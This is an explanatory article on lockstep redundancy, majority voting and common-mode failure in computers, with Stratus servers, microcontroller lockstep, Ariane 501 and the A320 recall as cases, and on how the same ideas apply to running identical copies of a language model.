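# Lockstep redundancy, common-mode failure and identical AI replicas

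## Faults, redundancy, voting and model replicas

In engineering, redundancy means using more units than a task needs, so that if one goes wrong, the system can carry on or at least stop before it does damage. In lockstep redundancy, a strict version of this, identical computers perform the same operations of the same program at the same time, or with a small fixed delay, and any difference between them reveals a fault. Spaceflight adopted redundant computers early. Lala and Harper (1994) recount in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* that a triply redundant IBM computer controlled the Saturn V moon rocket, while weight limits left the lunar module with a single computer. Businesses use lockstep in servers such as the Stratus ftServer.

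The main threat to redundant systems is common-mode failure, in which several units fail at nearly the same time from one shared cause. This matters for artificial intelligence because a developer can easily copy a trained model, run several copies and act only on the outputs they agree on. How much this helps depends on what goes wrong, and dependability engineers already have terms for the different ways a system can go wrong.

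### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure happens when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

A fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure, but neither step is certain. A fault may lie dormant for years until some input activates it. An error in memory that the program never reads again causes no failure. Redundancy acts between error and failure. When one unit's state goes wrong, the other units keep the error from reaching the output.

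A random hardware fault is a physical fault that occurs in one unit at an unpredictable time. For example, a charged particle from space may flip a bit in one computer's memory, changing a stored 0 to a 1. A second computer beside it, running the same program, will almost certainly not have the same bit flip at the same moment. *Random Hardware Failure*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, uses a narrower definition that covers only failures caused by hardware degradation. *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008), a NASA introduction to the field, also counts bit flips among randomly arriving faults, and this section uses that wider sense.

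A design fault, also called a systematic fault, is a mistake in the specification, the hardware design, the software or (for an AI model) the training, and every copy contains it. The international vocabulary entry *systematic failure* (Electropedia, 2014) defines such a failure as one related "in a deterministic way" to its cause, which can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar. Replacing a unit with another of the same type therefore doesn't remove the fault.

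Intel's Pentium processor became a famous example in 1994. The chip divided numbers using a lookup table, and Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, attributes its wrong answers to five missing entries. A later analysis, *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), found sixteen missing entries, of which five cause wrong answers, and traced them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition, whereas Intel had blamed a faulty script. In an example from the programming column *Undocumented Corner*, affected chips divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

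Pratt puts the rate of these errors at one in 9 billion divisions for randomly chosen double-precision numbers. But *Core Technologies* (1995) explained that the affected pairs of numbers always gave a wrong answer on any Pentium made before the fix. Two such chips dividing the same pair would have produced the same wrong quotient, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the error.

The Pentium is a clear example, though probably not a typical one. Butler knew of no safety-critical system lost to a hardware design error, but he called losses from errors in application software "quite numerous".

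Some incidents mix the two kinds of fault. Airbus (2025) announced in November that intense solar radiation may corrupt flight-control data on its A320 family. A working paper at ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes the root cause as a vulnerability in the software and hardware configuration of one flight computer. The radiation strikes at random, but every aircraft with that configuration has the vulnerability.

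### Comparing and voting

The simplest redundant arrangement is a pair of units with a comparator. Both units receive the same input, and the comparator blocks the output if their results differ. According to lecture notes from Florida State University, a mismatch shows that there is an error but not which unit made it. So the pair has to stop, or something else has to take over. Butler describes a "dual-dual" design in which a second pair takes over when the first shuts down, so it needs four processors to survive one fault.

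If one of three units is wrong, a majority voter lets the other two outvote it, and the correct output goes through without a pause. Engineers call this masking. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, and Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out its arithmetic for computers.

Let q be the probability that one unit gives a wrong output on a given task. Assume that the units fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system then fails when at least two of the three units are wrong:

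- All three are wrong with probability q³.
- Exactly two are wrong with probability 3q²(1 − q), because there are three ways to choose the sound unit.

The sum is 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³. For q = 0.01, this is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, so if each unit fails once in 100 tasks, the system fails about once in 3,400.

The gain shrinks as the units get worse, and at q = 0.5 it disappears. Beyond that point voting does harm, since the majority is usually wrong. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure. A single machine has a probability of about 0.37 of doing so. Using three machines with a single vote at the end lowers the probability of success to about 0.31. They raised it to 0.95 by voting more often, splitting the computer into 60 modules, tripling each and voting between them, on the assumption that the voters were perfect.

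Their units output a single binary digit, so two wrong units always agree. When an output can take many values, two wrong units may give different answers and leave no majority. For such outputs, 0.000298 is the probability that at least two units are wrong, and the probability that a wrong answer wins the vote is somewhat lower.

The assumption of independence matters far more than these refinements. The derivation multiplies q by q, which is valid only if one unit's failure makes the next unit's failure no more likely. If all three units always failed together, the system would fail with probability 0.01, the same as a single unit. Avižienis and colleagues note that identical units protect against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently, but not against design faults that the same input reliably triggers.

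Designers must take steps to make even physical faults independent. Lala and Harper require each unit to have its own power and clock, with electrical isolation between units. Aircraft designers may also put the units in different equipment bays in case of physical damage. Lala and Harper remark that redundancy by itself guarantees only a higher rate of faults, because there are more parts to break. The logic that manages the extra units can also contain mistakes. Butler reports that this logic was the source of most of the problems found in flight tests of an experimental F-16 fighter.

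### Availability, integrity and safety

Saying that redundancy makes a system "more reliable" blurs three separate properties. Availability means that the system keeps running and is ready to give service. Integrity here means that its outputs are correct. (Avižienis and colleagues reserve the word for the absence of improper changes to the system, but Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, refer to the integrity of output data, which is close to this sense.) Safety means that the outputs do no harm.

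With the same units, changing the rule that combines their outputs can greatly change how well the system achieves these properties. The values in the table are for q = 0.01, independent failures, binary outputs and a faultless comparator or voter.

| Arrangement | Correct output | No output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Two units that must agree | 0.9801 | 0.0198 | 0.0001 |
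| Three units, majority vote | 0.999702 | 0 | 0.000298 |
| Three units that must all agree | 0.970299 | 0.0297 | 0.000001 |

A pair of units with a comparator gives no output in nearly 2 percent of tasks, so it is less available than a single unit, but it passes a wrong output only a hundredth as often. Majority voting among three units delivers the correct output more often than the pair does, but it also passes about three times as many wrong outputs. Hitt and Mulcare describe this trade-off in general terms. They count a system as safe when its output is either correct or comes with a warning, and they note that a change that raises reliability can lower safety, or the reverse.

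Whether a system can safely stop producing output depends on its job. Lala and Harper describe jet engine controllers built from two computers. If one computer fails, the engine shuts down in flight, which is tolerable on an aircraft with more than one engine. An unstable fighter aircraft needs continuous control because it can go out of control without correct commands every 40 to 100 milliseconds. AT&T's goal for its most advanced telephone exchanges was an average of no more than three minutes of downtime a year. Wrongly connected calls mattered less, since the company could credit the customer.

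Evidence for one property is therefore poor evidence for another. Two flawed Pentiums in lockstep could run for years without interruption and get the same division wrong every time, which would give them full availability but no integrity on that input. Lala and Harper state the general rule in terms of inputs, where all channels may hold the same wrong value and still agree. Integrity does not guarantee safety either, because a system can meet its specification perfectly and still do harm if the specification is wrong.

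### What a copy of a language model is

A running language model is a large calculation that uses fixed numbers, called weights, set during training. Its input, the context, consists of the instructions, the user's question, any documents supplied, and the text the model has produced so far. This text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The calculation produces a score for every token that could come next.

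A separate step converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and T is a setting called the temperature. Take just two candidate tokens whose scores differ by 1. At T = 1 the higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.73. At T = 0.5 this rises to 0.88, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.62. A temperature of zero, by convention, means always taking the token with the highest score. The chosen token joins the context and the calculation starts again, so a different draw near the beginning can lead to a quite different answer.

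"Running another copy" of a model can therefore mean two things. An exact replica has the same weights and inputs as the original and computes bit-identical outputs when its hardware is sound. It is the counterpart of a lockstep computer, and its conditions are much the same as those Lala and Harper set for redundant machines, which must start in identical states, receive identical inputs and perform identical operations. If the temperature is above zero, exact replicas must also share their random draws. A sampled replica is a separate run of the same weights on the same input with its own random choices, so its output may differ. A mismatch between exact replicas is a sign of a fault in the machinery, while sampled replicas may disagree simply because their random draws differed.

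The vocabulary of fault tolerance applies fairly well to model replicas. A bit flip in one machine's memory is a random hardware fault that affects only that machine's copy, while a flaw that training has left in the weights is a design fault present in all copies. Deciding what counts as a failure is harder because no specification gives the right answer to every question a user might ask. Conventional systems have a milder form of this problem, and Avižienis and colleagues noted that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

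For an AI system, the failures of most concern are dangerous outputs, such as a harmful instruction to a machine or code that opens a security hole. Safety margin here means the measured reduction in the probability of a dangerous output, compared with a single unit. The reduction has to be measured because the fall from 0.01 to 0.000298 in the triple-redundancy example was calculated by assuming that units fail independently, which may not be true of actual replicas.

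How large is the safety margin when several replicas of one AI model do the same task and a comparator or voter combines their outputs? How much of that margin comes from catching hardware faults rather than the model's own mistakes?

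## How lockstep computers work and which faults they mask

Lockstep computers are designed to catch hardware faults. Stratus Computer, a Massachusetts company, was selling them in the 1980s. Dan Danz, a Stratus engineer, explained the design to an internet discussion group in *Stratus Fault Tolerant Architecture* (1992). He wrote partly to rebut what he considered slanted accounts from competitors' employees, so his enthusiasm warrants some skepticism, but he describes the mechanism in detail and is frank about its drawbacks.

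### Four sets of logic

A Stratus computer was a cabinet of circuit boards connected by a bus, a shared set of wires that carried data between the processors, the memory, and the disk and network controllers. Each major board held two copies of its logic. Both copies ran from the same clock, and a comparator on the board checked at every tick that their outputs matched. If they didn't match, the comparator switched off the circuits that put the board's data on the bus, and a red light showed technicians which board had failed.

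Each such board has a pair of units and a comparator, and it stops instead of passing on a wrong result. To keep the computer running, Stratus installed the boards in pairs. A processor board's partner, in another slot, performed the same operation on the same clock tick, so four sets of logic did the same work. Lecture notes from the University of Alabama in Huntsville call this the "pair and spare" principle, although both boards run all the time.

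With two pairs, nobody has to work out which of the four copies went wrong. A mismatch inside a board condemns the whole board, including its healthy half, and the partner is still there. The arithmetic of the previous section shows what this buys. Assume again that each copy is wrong in 1 task out of 100, that copies fail independently, that outputs are binary and that comparators are perfect:

- A single board gives no output with probability 0.0198, so both boards are silent with probability 0.0198², or about 0.0004.
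- A single board passes a wrong output with probability 0.0001, because both of its halves have to be wrong. With two boards, the probability that at least one does so is about 0.0002.
- In the remaining 0.9994 of tasks, the output is correct.

Majority voting among three units gave a wrong output with probability 0.0003 and always produced an output. The Stratus arrangement, which uses a fourth copy, let through somewhat fewer wrong outputs but occasionally stopped.

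Stratus also duplicated much of the hardware around the boards. Even-numbered slots drew power from one supply and odd-numbered slots from another, and nearly every signal travelled on two separate buses. But all the circuits took their timing from a single clock signal. Stratus relied on a very dependable clock component and offered a duplicate clock as an option.

Each controller board for disks, tapes and communication lines still compared its own two halves, but it did not run in step with its partner. The operating system coordinated the two boards, for instance by keeping identical data on two disks.

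Danz says some Stratus systems needed four times the ordinary amount of hardware. He thought this affordable because Stratus had to quadruple only the logic chips, which were cheap, and could just duplicate the expensive parts, mainly memory and disks. The machines still cost a lot. OpenPA's *Stratus Continuum*, a page on a hardware history site, lists base prices from $66,000 to $649,000 for a 1990s series in which four physical processors typically acted as one.

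### What happens when a board fails

Danz's account makes it possible to follow a hardware fault from start to finish:

1. A component fails on one board, and the outputs of the board's two halves differ at some clock tick.
2. The comparator cuts the board off the bus, which keeps the wrong data from reaching the rest of the computer.
3. The partner board carries on. Danz stresses that it does not "take over" as a backup would, since it was already doing the same work.
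4. The system recalculates how often the board has been failing. If the failures come too often, the system marks the board for replacement and reports it to Stratus over a remote service link.
5. Otherwise the board runs a series of self-tests. If it fails them, it needs replacing. If it passes, the error was probably transient, and the system brings the board back into step with its partner.

A technician can replace the failed board with the power on. Until the pair is complete again, the remaining board has no spare, but the computer keeps most of its protection against data corruption because that board still compares its own two halves. A second fault there would most likely stop the computer before it corrupted any data.

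### Identical down to the chip revision

Lockstep depends on fault-free copies always agreeing. The two halves of a board must pass through the same states at the same clock ticks, which engineers call determinism. Ordinary circuits break determinism in harmless ways. For example, designers often leave a bit free to be 0 or 1 when its value doesn't affect the result, which they call a "don't care" state. On a Stratus board, the two halves might settle on different values and the comparator would then shut down a working board, so Stratus banned such states.

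Manufacturers revise chips from time to time, usually to fix bugs. Danz says that the small differences in behaviour are harmless to every other architecture but can be "devastating" to a Stratus machine. If the old and new versions are on the same board, the comparator shuts the board down. If they are on partner boards, the two boards cannot get into step or stay in step. Each board carried a code for its type and revision, and the system rejected any incompatible board.

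A lockstep designer has to avoid mixing different versions of a chip, even though a mixture could expose a design fault such as the Pentium's division fault. If one half of a self-checking board had a flawed Pentium and the other a corrected one, the halves would disagree on any affected division, and the comparator would catch the fault. But the corrected chip might also differ from the old one in harmless ways, and each harmless difference would stop the board too.

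Timing also has to match, because it can change what software does. Shen, Heiser and Elphinstone, in *Fault Tolerance Through Redundant Execution on COTS Multicores*, give the example of a program with two threads, which are parts of a program that take turns on a processor. Each thread adds 1 to a shared counter and then tests whether the counter equals 1. Suppose two computers run this program, and the first thread pauses just before its addition on one computer and just after it on the other. When the second thread does its addition and test, the counter is 1 on one computer and 2 on the other, so the test gives different results and the copies diverge.

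Copies in strict lockstep pause at the same instruction, so both find the same count, even if the programmer expected a different one. A timing mistake that might have affected only one of two loosely coupled computers therefore affects both. The comparator can recognise a random hardware fault only because sound copies never differ, which also means that they contain the same design faults and encounter them at the same moment.

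### The ftServer: two copies on ordinary processors

Stratus later moved from specialised machines to the x86 processors of ordinary servers. Stratus and NEC, a Japanese electronics company, launched the first such product together in June 2001, according to NEC's *Fault Tolerant Server White Paper*. By 2017 NEC was developing the hardware and Stratus the software, and NEC was still supplying Stratus with hardware in 2021. Stratus sells the machine as the ftServer. It cost far less than its predecessors. Dice Insights' *Stratus Launches Latest Ultra-High-Availability Servers* (2012) gives a price of about $13,000 for the cheapest model of that year.

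An ftServer contains two identical modules, each with its own processors, memory, disks and connections. It runs standard versions of Windows, Linux or VMware and looks to the software like a single computer with a single operating system. *Apparatus and method for two computing elements in a fault-tolerant server* (Griffin and McLoughlin, 2005), a Stratus patent, defines lockstep for such machines as processors running substantially identical copies of the operating system and applications, and executing substantially identical streams of instructions at substantially the same time.

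Keeping ordinary processors in step is difficult. NEC warns that a deviation of a few hundred picoseconds (trillionths of a second) can be critical. Modern processors also adjust their speed and voltage to temperature and power use, which makes their behaviour less deterministic. The ftServer uses the same Intel processors as other servers, but according to NEC it needs them to run in a special mode, and it relies on an NEC control chip between the modules. Stratus' *Fault-Tolerant Systems* attributes the synchronisation to field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a manufacturer can configure after production.

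The ftServer has two copies of the processor logic, whereas the older Stratus design had four, so a mismatch alone does not show which copy is faulty. Shen and colleagues conclude that the only safe option for a system with two copies is to shut down. But the ftServer keeps running after a mismatch, so it must have another way to identify the faulty copy.

Somers, Huang and colleagues, in *Fault-tolerant computer system with voter delay buffer*, another Stratus patent, explain one way to get it. They first reject three simpler methods. Blaming the processor with the worse history of errors had proved unacceptably inaccurate. A third processor would settle the matter by majority but adds cost and complexity. Halting both processors for diagnosis can severely disrupt the service. Their design keeps both running and delays only the output:

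1. A comparator checks the two output streams bit by bit. While they match, the server sends one of them on to the disks and networks.
2. On a mismatch, the server stops sending. It stores each processor's output in a separate buffer, so that nothing possibly corrupt gets out and nothing is lost.
3. Both processors continue to receive input and to work, while diagnostic routines look for a malfunction in each.
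4. If the diagnosis points to one processor, the server isolates it and releases the other's stored output.
5. If the diagnosis is inconclusive, the server falls back on a priority ranking, based for example on how many errors each processor has had to correct in the past, and keeps the one that ranks higher.

The fifth step is the weak point because the server must guess which processor is faulty, which the self-checking boards of 1992 never had to do. The guess relies on much the same evidence that the inventors had found too inaccurate when used alone, although only for cases that diagnosis could not settle. Suppose, with invented figures, that diagnosis settles 95 percent of mismatches and that the ranking correctly identifies the faulty processor in 60 percent of the rest. The server would then isolate the sound processor and release the faulty one's output in 2 percent of mismatches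 (0.05 × 0.4).

A patent on a design does not prove that every model on sale uses it. According to NEC's account of the shipped hardware, the control chip monitors all traffic and error signals and immediately isolates any subsystem that reports a hardware error. The processors' and memories' own checking circuits presumably detect many faults this way, so there is no need to guess which subsystem is faulty.

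#### Inputs, outputs and resynchronisation

Both modules must receive each input at the same point in their work, since a difference of even one tick could make them diverge. In Somers and colleagues' design, the input-output hardware forwards incoming data to both processors. For outgoing requests, NEC's control chip merges the processors' two identical requests into one, so the server does not write the same record or send the same message twice.

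The disks and network ports do not run in lockstep. One device is active while another stands by, and the driver (the program that operates the device) switches between them after a failure. On an ordinary server, a fatal error on the connection to a device can crash the operating system. In NEC's ftServer, the control chip cuts the device off and reports to the operating system that it has been unplugged, an event that Windows and Linux can handle. This works only with drivers that tolerate sudden removal, and NEC warns that unsuitable ones can still cause a system failure.

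Errors can come from electrical noise or cosmic rays as well as broken parts, according to NEC, so a module that passes its diagnostic tests goes back into service. If errors on a module reach a set number within a set time, the server takes it out of service so it can be replaced.

A returning module must have exactly the same contents as the one that kept working. The server first copies the memory while programs continue to run, and recopies any part that changes. It then briefly halts everything, transfers the last changes and the processor's internal state, resets both processors on the same clock tick and resumes. NEC says the pause is too short to affect running services.

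#### The uptime figures

Stratus' *Providing 99.999% of Availability for Unmatched Server Uptime* promises at least 99.999% availability, or at most about five minutes of downtime a year. NEC gives the same percentage but notes that it calculated this value theoretically. There is also an observed figure, though it comes from Stratus itself. In September 2012, a counter on the company's home page showed average availability of 99.99988% over the previous 60 days, according to Dice Insights. At that rate, a server would be down for about 38 seconds a year.

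NEC says that component failures are about twice as frequent in these servers as in a normal server, because there are twice as many components, and that the higher availability comes from continuing to operate through failures. The percentages measure only availability, not integrity.

#### What Stratus does about software errors

Stratus advertises protection against software errors too. It says its Automated Uptime Layer, which works with lockstep, can "anticipate and prevent many software errors". Its diagnostic tools record software problems and report them to Stratus, whose staff can try to correct them before they recur. The company also says its hardened device drivers make Windows considerably more reliable.

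Some of this is plausible, since a carefully written driver contains fewer design faults and a good crash report helps a programmer to remove one. But neither benefit needs a second processor. Stratus' *ftServer*, a product brief from 2018, says the lockstep firmware itself keeps the server running after a hardware component fails. Stratus also doesn't quantify "many", so the share of software errors that its tools prevent is unknown.

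NEC sells both the ftServer and clusters, in which separate servers stand ready to restart a program that has stopped. It says clusters cover both hardware and software failures. It promotes the ftServer as protection against hardware failures that requires no changes to applications.

### The ztC Endurance does not use lockstep

Penguin Solutions, which now sells Stratus products, offers two fault-tolerant lines. Its *Enable Continuous Availability From the Data Center to the Edge* describes the ftServer as executing all processing in lockstep. The newer ztC Endurance instead has one active compute module and one on standby, as Stratus' *Using Maintenance Mode* explains. When the system detects that the active module is degrading or has failed, a process called Smart Exchange activates the standby module, copies the data in use and redirects the disks and network connections to it. The software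 pauses, usually for less than a second. Penguin Solutions' July 2025 user's guide, *ztC Endurance 3xx0, 5xx0, 7xx0, and 9xx0 Systems*, gives the same description.

The ztC Endurance uses very fast failover (switching to a backup) rather than lockstep. Its backup module has to wait for activation and a copy of the data, so it is not executing the same instructions as its partner.

This changes which hardware faults the system can catch. With only one module working, it has no second result to compare, so it depends on error signals and prediction. According to a Stratus datasheet, the software monitors nearly 500 alarm points so that it can act before a part fails. A processor that produced a wrong sum without setting off an alarm could still pass it to the disk, whereas an ftServer would probably have caught the mismatch.

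The stated availability is nevertheless higher, at 99.99999 percent, if the customer uses authorised parts, keeps a support contract and installs the recommended updates. That allows about three seconds of downtime a year. Servo Dynamics' *Stratus ztC Endurance*, a distributor's description, gives the interruption during a switch as about 1.2 seconds, so three switches in a year would use up this allowance. The stated availability therefore seems to depend on switches being rare.

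### Lockstep inside a microcontroller

Lockstep has also spread to small, cheap chips. A microcontroller is a single-chip computer that controls a device such as a car's brakes or an industrial motor. Microchip's *Dual CPU Core* describes a typical arrangement: two identical processor cores run the same program, and a comparator continuously checks that their internal states match. If they differ, the chip resets. It does not identify the faulty core or continue on the other one, so the second core adds integrity but not availability, and the device must tolerate the restart.

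Two cores on one chip share a power supply, a clock and a few square millimetres of silicon. A brief dip in voltage could disturb both at once. If both were executing the same instruction, they might make the same error, and the comparator would not detect it. Many designers therefore run the second core slightly behind the first.

Antmicro, an engineering company, describes such a design for the VeeR EL2, an openly available processor core. A "shadow core" receives every input a fixed number of clock cycles after the main core. The circuit delays the main core's outputs by the same number of cycles, so the comparator always compares results for the same instruction. AMD offers a similar configurable delay for its MicroBlaze processor.

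With a delay of two cycles, for example, the main core executes instruction 100 while the shadow core executes instruction 98. A voltage dip at that moment might corrupt an addition in one core and a memory address in the other. The two errors reach the comparator at different times and are probably different, so the comparator detects mismatches. Antmicro emphasises deliberate attacks of the same kind. To go undetected, an attacker would have to know the delay and disturb the shadow core in exactly the same way as the main core, that many cycles later.

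The delay helps only against brief disturbances. A supply voltage that stays too low can still affect both cores at the same instruction. The delay also doesn't protect anything outside the duplicated part. In the VeeR EL2, only the main core has access to the memories, and the shadow core gets a delayed copy of what the main core reads. If the memory holds a wrong value, both cores calculate with it and produce the same result. In its documentation, AMD therefore calls for either a duplicate memory or one with an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits that let the circuit detect and repair a flipped bit.

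Antmicro also protects the lockstep circuit's own control signals. The circuit can represent "true" by the four bits 0110 and "false" by 1001, and it treats the other fourteen patterns as errors. The two valid patterns differ in every position, so all four bits would have to flip to turn one into the other.

### A flipped bit and a program bug in the same server

Suppose a bank's ftServer has two modules, A and B, which both hold a customer's balance of 1,000 in memory. A cosmic ray flips the bit that stands for 512 in module A, and the balance there becomes 488. Such errors occur in practice. Shen and colleagues cite a rate of about one single-bit memory failure per 1,700 machines over 30 days of computing time.

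The error has no effect until a program reads that memory, and then the error-correcting circuits will usually repair the bit. If they miss it and the customer withdraws 100, module A calculates a new balance of 388 while module B calculates 900. In the design of Somers and colleagues, the comparator detects that the two outputs differ, and the server holds both back.

If diagnosis finds the fault in module A, the server isolates that module and writes 900 to the disks. Module A then passes its self-tests, because a flipped bit leaves no lasting damage. The server copies module B's memory, which holds the correct balance, into module A, and the two run in step again. The customer notices nothing. But if the error-correcting circuits and the diagnostic routines both miss the flipped bit, the server goes by its priority ranking and might write 388 instead.

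Suppose the hardware is sound but a programmer has reserved only 16 bits for each balance, which is enough for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A customer has a balance of 30,000 and deposits another 10,000. The total of 40,000 doesn't fit, so the calculation wraps round to 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. Modules A and B both produce this result on the same clock tick, so the comparator finds a match and the server writes the wrong balance to both disks.

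No error count rises and no warning light comes on. If a technician replaced module A with a new one, the server would copy module B's memory into it, including the faulty program and the wrong balance. A bug that crashed the operating system would stop both modules together, because they share a single operating system, but Stratus's monitoring could report the crash. The monitoring would not detect a wrong balance in the right format, so the bank would probably hear of it first from the customer.

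## Common-mode failure and its arithmetic

The wrong bank balance that both modules computed is a small example of a common-mode failure, in which, as Lala and Harper put it, redundant copies suffer faults nearly simultaneously, generally from a single cause. Other kinds of failure can look much the same from outside. Imagine a railway with two signalling computers, either of which can control the trains alone:

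- The cooling in their room breaks down and both computers overheat, or both run a program that can't handle 29 February. These are common-mode failures, because one cause reaches both computers.
- The only cable from the computers to the signals breaks. The cable is a single point of failure, a part with no substitute, and its loss stops the system although both computers are healthy.
- One computer stops, its work moves to the other, and the extra load stops that one too. This is a cascade. The second computer would have kept running if the first had.
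- A fan breaks in one computer, and before anyone repairs it a memory chip fails in the other. These are independent faults that happen to coincide.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, since the cooling plant, for instance, is also a single point of failure. Terminology also varies. Hitt and Mulcare reserve "common-mode fault" for a single physical fault that disables all the similar units, and call a development mistake present in every copy a "generic fault". Lala and Harper's wider usage covers both the overheated room and the leap-day bug. The wider usage is more useful for calculating probabilities, because either cause makes it wrong to multiply q by q.

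The word "simultaneously" is also open to dispute. Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, leave it out and count any failures attributable to a common cause. In the nuclear plants they wrote about, identical parts with the same weakness had often failed at different times because their manufacture, surroundings and use differed slightly. Such failures look random until examined closely. Wyman and Johnson add that very good quality control may make a common-mode failure more likely by making the parts more alike.

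### Sources of shared faults

Lala and Harper classify faults by nature (accidental or intentional), origin and persistence (permanent or temporary). Origin covers three distinctions: whether the cause is physical or human, whether it is inside or outside the system, and whether it arises in design or in operation. They set intentional faults aside as a security matter, which leaves four two-way distinctions and 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

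Hardware redundancy can handle physical faults that arise inside a unit during operation. All the other combinations could affect several units at once, but only five of them make practical sense:

| Kind of common-mode fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Transient, external | Lightning, strong radio signals, a spell of heat |
| Permanent, external | Lasting harm from sand, salt water or dust |
| Intermittent, design | A mistake that shows only under some conditions |
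| Permanent, design | A mistake that shows all the time |
| Interaction | An operator's error |

By 1994, Lala and Harper considered the problem of random hardware faults solved in computers that can tolerate any behaviour from a broken unit, even sending different values to different partners. They wrote that common-mode failures had become the dominant cause of failure in correctly designed machines of this type.

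This is the judgement of two experienced designers, who give no failure counts to support it. They also concede that models for predicting common-mode failures either did not exist or were too immature to be useful. "Dominant" refers to a share of the total, so if engineers eliminate most random failures, the share of common-mode failures rises even if their number stays the same. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make a similar point about design faults in *Modelling software design diversity*, where they say that redundancy's success against hardware failures has left a larger proportion of failures due to design.

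### Avoidance, removal and tolerance

Lala and Harper know of no single remedy, so they recommend three layers of defence. One is avoidance, which means keeping shared faults out of the design, for example by using proven components or formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking a design). When their laboratory wrote a formal specification for part of a parallel computer, it found an omission that could have halted every channel at once. The inputs that would have triggered it were too unusual for normal testing but could realistically have occurred. Lala and Harper also classify design diversity as avoidance, because it tries to confine each design fault to one unit.

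Removal means finding faults before the system enters service, through reviews, simulations and tests. Lala and Harper particularly favour inserting faults into a working machine. The code that manages redundancy rarely runs in normal use, so its mistakes can otherwise go unnoticed until a real emergency.

The third layer, tolerance, operates while the system is in service. A watchdog timer can raise an alarm when a program stops responding, and a plausibility check can reject an absurd output. The system may then run the task again, switch to a different version of the program, or skip ahead to new inputs that may not trigger the same fault. Before it tries any of these, it must check whether the other units have the same problem, because a broken part in a single unit can set off the same alarms.

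Lala and Harper suggest that if each of three layers stops 99 percent of the common-mode faults that reach it, only 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of them, or one in a million, will get through. They admit that this is not a rigorous analysis. Multiplying the three figures assumes that a fault that escapes one layer is no more likely than any other to escape the next. This assumption is weak because testers will probably also overlook a condition that the designers overlooked.

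### Ariane flight 501

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket failed on its first flight, Flight 501, in June 1996. Its two inertial reference units, which track a vehicle's position and motion, had identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby. According to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), the active unit detected a numeric overflow, a value too large for the space reserved for it, and shut itself down as designed. The standby unit had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, so the rocket had no working unit left and was lost.

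Each unit reached the overflow through its own calculation, running the same program on the same flight, so the double failure was neither a cascade nor a coincidence. Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because the partner is almost certainly healthy, but when the fault is in shared software, shutting down removes both units. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* accordingly lists among the corrective measures a review of how the rocket's systems manage double failures.

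A system can have a long record of good service and still suffer a common-mode failure. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 that lost all three of its primary flight control computers at almost the same time as it touched down at Taipei in June 2020. This left it without ground spoilers, thrust reversers or automatic brakes. The pilots braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software involved had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other report of the problem. The triggering conditions were evidently very rare, but they affected all three computers together, so having three gave no more protection than having one.

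### The Salem breakers

Hardware alone can cause a common-mode failure. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the emergency shutdown relied on circuit breakers that had to open when their control voltage dropped. Wyman and Johnson explain that a coil in each breaker held back a spring, which was supposed to open the breaker when the coil released it. But nobody lubricated the mechanism's pivots, and the spring was too weak to overcome the extra friction. All the breakers had the same mechanism, so none of them would open on low voltage.

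Lala and Harper would probably call this a design fault, since their category includes mistakes in maintenance procedures. The breakers may not have become stuck on the same day, since friction presumably built up at a different rate in each, but what mattered was that none could open when the plant needed them to. Comparing them beforehand would not have revealed the fault, because a healthy breaker and a stuck one are both closed during normal operation.

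### The A320 recall

The Airbus recall of November 2025 is harder to classify. It followed an incident on 30 October, when a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the official summary reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that collects American accident records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the event lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switchover between elevator and aileron computers, which control pitch and roll.

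Investigators have established little about the cause. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor. *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026), from the European aviation regulator EASA, states that a "malfunction" of the computer may have contributed. EASA warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. It had therefore ordered airlines to replace the affected version, L104, with the older L103+ before the next flight. The problem may have affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. The American investigation was still open in May 2026.

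Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that new software can make a computer vulnerable to radiation because software is often part of the protection. When he helped develop the landing gear software for the Airbus A380, his team stored three copies of every critical value so that the program could detect a flipped bit and restore the correct value. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that lacked such safeguards and that no other channel cross-checked, though he says this is a guess.

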